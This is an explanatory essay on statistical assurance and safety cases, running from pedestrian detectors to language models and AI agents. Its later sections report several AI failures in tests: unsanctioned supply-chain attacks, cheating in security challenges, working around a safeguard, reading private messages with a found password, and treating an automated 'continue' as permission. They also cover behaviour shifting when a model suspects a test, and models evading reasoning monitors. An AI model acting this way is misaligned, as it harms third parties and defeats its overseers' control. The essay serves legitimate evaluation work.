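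Failure-free operation is easier to interpret when there is good reason to expect a system to have no faults. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of reviewers who are 95% confident that a conventional system has none. After n hours without a failure, the cautious form of Bayesian inference used for road tests gives them at least about a 96% chance of another 10n failure-free hours. For an observer with no prior belief, the chance would be only 9%.

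The 95% belief that the system has no faults already guarantees at least a 95% chance that it will operate without failure, since a system without faults never fails. The hours of testing raise this worst-case figure by little more than one percentage point, so almost all the assurance comes from examining the design.

Bloomfield and Rushby use this reasoning to justify confidence bootstrapping, the gradual expansion of a deployment. A product might have a target of a billion hours without a failure over its lifetime but run for only 100,000 hours in its first year, and supporting the first-year target would take 10,000 hours of testing. They acknowledge that early users face a higher estimated risk, but consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the start.

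This reasoning doesn't apply to a pedestrian detector, because reviewers already know that the detector makes intrinsic errors. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible at present to understand a network's inner workings as well as the reasoning requires. Reviewers could have good grounds to believe that a simple fallback is free of such errors, but not that the network it protects is.

### The case against numerical confidence

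In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) wrote that they knew of little evidence that any proposed method for quantifying confidence would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters of a method usually presented one example with a plausible result instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. According to slides by Rushby (2017), Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals and constructed counterexamples to them.

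A plausible result is weak evidence because whoever chooses the inputs can adjust them until the result looks right. Researchers could avoid this by calculating the confidence in old safety arguments without knowing what happened later, then comparing it with the accident records.

The recent experiments only partly answer this criticism. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance presented a demonstration, and Herd, Heinemann and colleagues showed that confidence moves in the expected direction. Herd and colleagues went further and simulated 5,000 trials in eight situations with known failure rates, and their estimates approached the true values. But the simulation followed the method's assumptions, including a constant failure rate in each situation and perfect knowledge of which situation applied. None of these studies tested whether reviewers make better decisions when they have the numbers.

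Measuring the strength of a safety argument is still useful in practice. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives at its strictest level, then 69, 62 and 26 at the lower ones. Rushby argues that if the strictest level gives a compelling argument, the lower levels must give weaker ones, and that engineers need some idea of how much weaker. Numbers can also help reviewers see which doubts matter most. In the calculation with five premises, they can see that improving the claimed rate would be a poor use of money even if they don't believe the exact figure of 5%.

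### Arguing until no unanswered doubt remains

Bloomfield and Rushby developed an alternative called Assurance 2.0. Its goal is an argument that is "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would overturn its conclusion. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, considers this necessary for a compelling justification. Engineers using the method look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim or the argument for it might be wrong.

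For premise 2, a reviewer might write, "Everyone photographed at dusk wore light clothing." The engineers treat this as a separate claim and look for evidence for and against it. If it is true, they have to collect more images or restrict when the car may drive, and if it is false, the evidence against it becomes part of the safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method, recommends recording defeaters and the responses to them, and using these records to assess confidence. Later reviewers can then see which objections the team considered.

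Bloomfield and Rushby do use numbers, as in their 95% example, and they recommend measures of how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. But according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), they don't think one number can represent confidence in a whole argument. They instead consider the support for the claim, the attempts to refute it and the doubts that remain.

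*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sorts the remaining doubts into four kinds, three of them from Bloomfield and Rushby. The pedestrian argument could raise all four:

- Deductiveness doubt concerns the logic. The argument would have a gap if it multiplied the two failure rates without a premise that the fallback's rate applies to the network's misses.
- Evidential doubt concerns the quality of the evidence, such as labels that omit people at dusk.
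- Interior doubt concerns a valid step that is unsound in the actual context of use. A 40-metre stopping distance may be enough on dry roads but not on ice.
- Contextual doubt concerns outside conditions beyond the developer's control, such as the arrival of a new kind of scooter.

The search for defeaters depends on who conducts it. A team that has never considered a person in a lion costume won't write a defeater about one. A long list of answered objections can therefore make a safety case look more complete than it is. Independent reviewers and incident reports can add objections, but on an open street nobody can establish that the list is finished. Someone also has to judge whether the probability and consequences of a remaining doubt are small enough to accept.

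Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want safety to depend on the network as little as possible. They prefer several layers of protection, with simpler systems guarding more complex ones. The pedestrian argument would then depend more on premise 4 than on premise 3. But they acknowledge that building a guard for a self-driving car is hard without using machine learning to perceive the road. If the fallback needs its own camera network to find pedestrians, the doubts about test data and measured error rates apply to it too.

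## What changes for language models and AI agents?

Unlike a pedestrian detector, a general-purpose language model has no single task, no fixed list of classes and no single right answer for each input. People ask it to summarize a contract, plan a wedding or explain a rash, and many different answers to each request would be good. An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as by searching the web, editing files or sending messages. It may take hundreds of steps to finish one task, and any of them can go wrong.

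### Nominal conditions without a list of inputs

For these systems, nominal conditions mean ordinary requests, intact hardware and no attacker. Nobody can list those requests in advance. The operational profile is unknown until people start using the system, and it changes whenever they find a new use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, but the context for a chatbot can change with almost every user.

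Nominal inputs are also harder to distinguish from attacks. Text hidden in a web page that tells an agent to forward the user's passwords is an attack, and so is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. A plainly worded request for something forbidden is harder to classify. The user may mean harm, but developers expect such requests and train the model to decline them, so it makes sense to treat them as nominal.

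Often there is no ground truth to compare an answer with. Lee and colleagues note that testers then argue instead that a new system is no worse than the person or program it replaces, which may never have been certified either. Safety requirements are somewhat easier to check than quality, because they usually forbid something. For example, an agent told to tidy one folder must not delete files in another. But each output still has to be checked against the rule, and when there are thousands of outputs, the checker is usually another language model, which makes intrinsic errors of its own.

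### A rate instead of a yes or no

Random sampling and batch effects can change a model's answer to the same request, so the model refuses a given request with some probability. Its rate of harmful outputs is the average probability of a harmful output across requests, weighted by how often each request is made.

Very different models can have the same harmful rate. In this invented example, both have a rate of 1%:

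| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| When it gives a harmful output | Always, for 1% of requests | 1% of the time, for every request |
| Harmful outputs when 1,000 requests are run once | About 10 | About 10 |
| Requests with at least one harmful output in ten runs | 1% | 9.6% |

Running each request once can't distinguish model A from model B. A developer could look for what model A's ten bad requests have in common, but would find no such pattern in model B's. Repeating a request doesn't change whether model A's answer is harmful, but a user who sends model B the same request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

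### Refusals that change with the seed

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested how real models behave between these extremes. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 plainly worded harmful requests 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model, the judge, labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

The 20 labels were not all the same for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Temperature explained part of this. With five seeds at temperature 1, 13% to 24% of the requests got mixed labels, compared with 5% to 12% at temperature 0.

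These figures overstate how often a model switches between refusing and doing real harm. If partial answers count as refusals, the average share of requests with mixed labels falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. Refusals varied most on topics where the rule itself is unclear. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. By this standard, 89% of 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, but none of 15 requests about self-harm were.

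Some of the variation came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text with all five seeds for 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels to nine of them. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other requests, it could account for about 51 of the 81 requests with mixed labels. For Llama 3.1, the judge gave mixed labels to only one of 643 requests with identical text, so most of that model's variation was probably real.

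Larsen also estimated how many runs a tester needs. For Llama 3.1, a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers for 92.5% of the requests, and the majority of three answers matched it for 95.1%. But the majority label is a poor reference for safety, because a model that refuses a request 19 times and complies once counts as refusing, even though the one compliant answer may be harmful. If a model complied 5% of the time, three runs would show only refusals 86% of the time.

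A user needs no skill to exploit this variation and can simply ask again. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, at least one of the 20 answers complied fully. For half of these, the expected number of tries before the first full compliance was two or less. The study would have missed most cases of rarer compliance, since a model that complies 1% of the time has an 82% chance of never complying in 20 runs.

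Larsen recommends lower temperatures for safety-critical uses. But Joshi and colleagues point out that, with deterministic decoding, a prompt that produces a dangerous answer once will do so reliably. In Larsen's own experiment, full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, though this may be because answers at that temperature were less coherent. All four models are small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

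### Success in all of k attempts

Users who rely on an agent every day need it to succeed every time. A measure of this is the probability of success in all of k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, this is

P(all k succeed) = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of ten successes in a row. Harmful behaviour calls for the opposite measure, the probability that something happens at least once:

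P(at least one in k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Probability per run | In all ten runs | At least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 11% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 6.3% | Almost 0 | 48% |
| 1% | Almost 0 | 9.6% |

Two agents that both average 90% over many tasks can differ greatly in how consistently they complete each one. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, and tries each task ten times, it will succeed every time on about 35% of the tasks. An agent that always completes nine-tenths of the tasks and always fails the rest will succeed every time on 90% of them. The second agent is easier to use safely, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

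In a recent test of a dangerous skill, two AI models were almost perfectly consistent. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, built a simulated company network and asked models to gain administrative control of part of it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives several caveats, including that the testers had disabled the models' safeguards, that no human defenders watched the network, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended.

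By the same reasoning as the zero-failure bound, 12 successes in 12 runs rule out only success rates below 78% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 78%, an agent would complete ten runs in a row 8% of the time. Showing a 90% chance of ten in a row with the same confidence would take about 285 runs without a failure. At $168 each, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in this test, those runs would cost nearly $50,000.

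### What reliability costs in task length

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, rates models by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. A model completes tasks at its 50% horizon half the time and tasks at its 80% horizon four times out of five. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours and its 80% horizon at about 3 hours. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cuts the task length by a factor of at least five. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the exact factor is unknown.

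An 80% success rate is still far too low for most safety functions. METR doesn't give a 99% horizon in these figures, but two simple assumptions suggest its size. If the chance of failure were the same in every hour of a task, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. METR measured a shorter 80% horizon of 3 hours. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through METR's two values, plotted against the logarithm of task length, gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the two measured points, but both are in minutes.

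The UK AISI runs can't be placed on METR's time-horizon scale, which is based on how long tasks take a person. GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours is how long the computer took to complete a run.

### Harmful actions that nobody requested

An agent can also do harm while trying to complete a legitimate task. In July 2026, UK AISI found that agents in one of its security tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, which used several models. At that rate, a tester who made only ten runs would have had a 43% chance of seeing no such action.

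UK AISI then built a simulation to measure such behaviour safely. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models difficult security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed reachable. They counted how often a model tried to plant harmful code in third-party software unrelated to the challenge. They switched off OpenAI's safeguards against such actions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

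If a behaviour occurs in 6.3% of runs, ten runs would miss it about half the time (0.937¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). It takes 47 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The zero rate observed for GPT-5.5 is also uncertain, because it comes from a smaller set of scenarios. If that set had provided 50 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence.

The rates depend heavily on the instructions. In ten scenarios that had often produced the behaviour in early tests, GPT-6 Astra completed the behaviour in 26 of 50 runs. When Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 runs.

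Asking for permission was a weak safeguard. In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator about a specific action in 82% of runs, while the two older models never asked. No operator was there, and GPT-6 Astra received an automated message to continue using its best judgement. It treated this message as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after writing in its reasoning that the message was probably automated.

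### Error bars

A rate from a limited number of runs needs an error bar. *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, in The Decoder, describes UK AISI's test of five models for cheating in security challenges. GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, with a 95% margin of about three percentage points. The other four models had rates between 7.8% and 12.6%. If each had a similar number of runs, the difference between the highest and lowest rates is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-5.5 (11.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) could easily be due to chance.

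Souly and colleagues ran each of 100 scenarios five times. If all 500 or so runs were independent, the margins would be roughly four points on the 29.2% and two on the 6.3%. But runs of the same scenario, like successive frames from one street, tend to resemble one another. If m runs share a scenario and the correlation between them is ρ, the number of independent runs they are worth is approximately

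effective runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0, all 500 runs count as independent. With ρ = 1, the five runs of each scenario always end the same way, so the 500 runs give only as much information as 100, and the margins grow to about nine and five points. Even then, the gap between the two models is too wide for chance to explain. For a fixed budget, new scenarios are therefore usually more informative than repeats, although only repeats show how much a model varies within a scenario.

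Precise estimates soon become expensive. Measuring a rate of 6.3% to within one percentage point takes about 2,270 independent runs, which would cost about $380,000 at $168 per run. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that helps testers spend their computing budget where it improves the estimates most.

### Two tests that disagree

Error bars don't cover the choice of test scenarios. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in OpenAI's own tests. UK AISI found the opposite. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, gives figures for one of OpenAI's simulations, which produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol over 54,218 tasks. Astra's flagged actions included changing a script to get around a safeguard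 and using a password it had found to read private messages.

Both results can be right, because the tests cover different situations. Suppose both models did the same number of tasks in OpenAI's simulation, and actual use is a mixture of tasks like OpenAI's and scenarios like UK AISI's. Astra's rate of serious incidents is about 0.07 percentage points lower on the first kind and about 23 points higher on the second. Astra would therefore be more dangerous overall if more than about one task in 320 resembled UK AISI's scenarios. This calculation is only an illustration, since the tests count different actions and UK AISI had switched off the safeguards. Still, a claim that a model is "no worse than the last one" can depend on a fraction of a percent of its use, which nobody can know before deployment.

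UK AISI's rates do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. A language model wrote the scenarios with guidance on what was likely to elicit the behaviour, so they overrepresent the situations in which it occurs. But the rates may be too low for those scenarios, because some runs reached their limit before the model had finished.

### Rare behaviour at deployment scale

Even a very low rate matters when a system has many users. OpenAI's simulation produced about one serious flag for Astra per 1,600 tasks. At the same rate, a service that handles a million tasks a day would produce more than 600 serious flags daily.

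Tests can miss much rarer behaviour altogether. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of including such an answer, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 a day. By the zero-failure bound, testers would need three million conversations without a dangerous answer to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million.

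The acceptable failure rate depends on the harm. A hundred rude answers a day are a nuisance, while a single answer that helps someone build a biological weapon could be a catastrophe. Bloomfield and Rushby regard assurance as a justified limit on how often a particular failure occurs. For general-purpose AI they rely more on resilience, the ability to recover after a failure, but they say it isn't directly applicable where the harm is irreversible.

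### Models that recognize a test

A test doesn't measure how a model behaves in real use if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently because of it. A model might follow the rules more carefully when it appears to be under observation, which would make the measured rate of violations too low. It might also ignore the rules because nothing in a simulation is real, which would make the rate too high.

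Suppose a model treats half of its test runs as tests and the other half as real, and takes a harmful action in 6% of all runs. If it takes harmful actions only when it thinks it is being tested, the rate in real use could be zero. If it takes them only when it thinks the situation is real, the rate is 12%. More runs don't help to decide between these cases.

Souly and colleagues call this problem simulation awareness and consider it the main limitation of their results. GPT-6 Astra often wrote in its reasoning about whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes used the possibility of a simulation to justify an attack. The researchers believe this may have caused some of the harmful actions. But the model also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was false. In one case, it counted 63 characters in a 64-character string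 and concluded that the string was fake. The possibility of a simulation may therefore have been an excuse for the attacks rather than their cause.

They made the simulation more realistic and searched the model's reasoning for remarks about the simulation. This search can miss cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't write that it has. Evidence from outside simulations also helps. In the July incident the targets were real, although 17 of the 19 harmful actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and none from Astra. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which UK AISI published in November, examined the most serious case and how the model's statements related to its choice to attack.

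### Safety cases from AI developers

Developers of the most capable models publish system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards. To serve as a safety case, a table of rates in a system card would also need an argument for why those rates make a particular use acceptably safe.

OpenAI proposed going further on 28 September 2026, the day UK AISI published its finding about Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The requirement would apply before release because agents can already cause harm during training and testing. OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational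 north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI writes that it can't yet fully rely on alignment (a model's tendency to act as intended) to prevent harm. During training, the company therefore depends more on isolating the model from the internet and monitoring its actions.

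The role of run rates depends on the kind of safety case. What Lee and colleagues call an inability argument claims that a model can't cause a certain harm even if it tries. A single success refutes that claim, however many other runs fail. The argument also goes out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in the simulated network might have supported one for that model, but they aren't evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in every completed run. UK AISI adds that better software around the model, a larger budget or human help could improve the results further.

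If a model can cause the harm, the developer has to argue that it rarely tries to and that safeguards stop it when it does. The two rates multiply, as they do for a robot's network and its fallback. If an agent attempts a harmful action in 6.3% of difficult runs and the safeguards miss 2% of attempts, about one run in 800 ends in harm. The 2% figure is hard to support because attempts are rare. A test of 500 runs would include only about 32. Even if the safeguards stopped all 32, their true failure rate could be as high as 9% at 95% confidence, and harm could occur once in about 180 runs.

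Developers can obtain more attempts by telling a model to misbehave and testing whether the monitor notices. OpenAI did this and found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their reasoning. Such tests provide plenty of data on instructed attempts, but the failure rate that matters is for attempts the model makes on its own.
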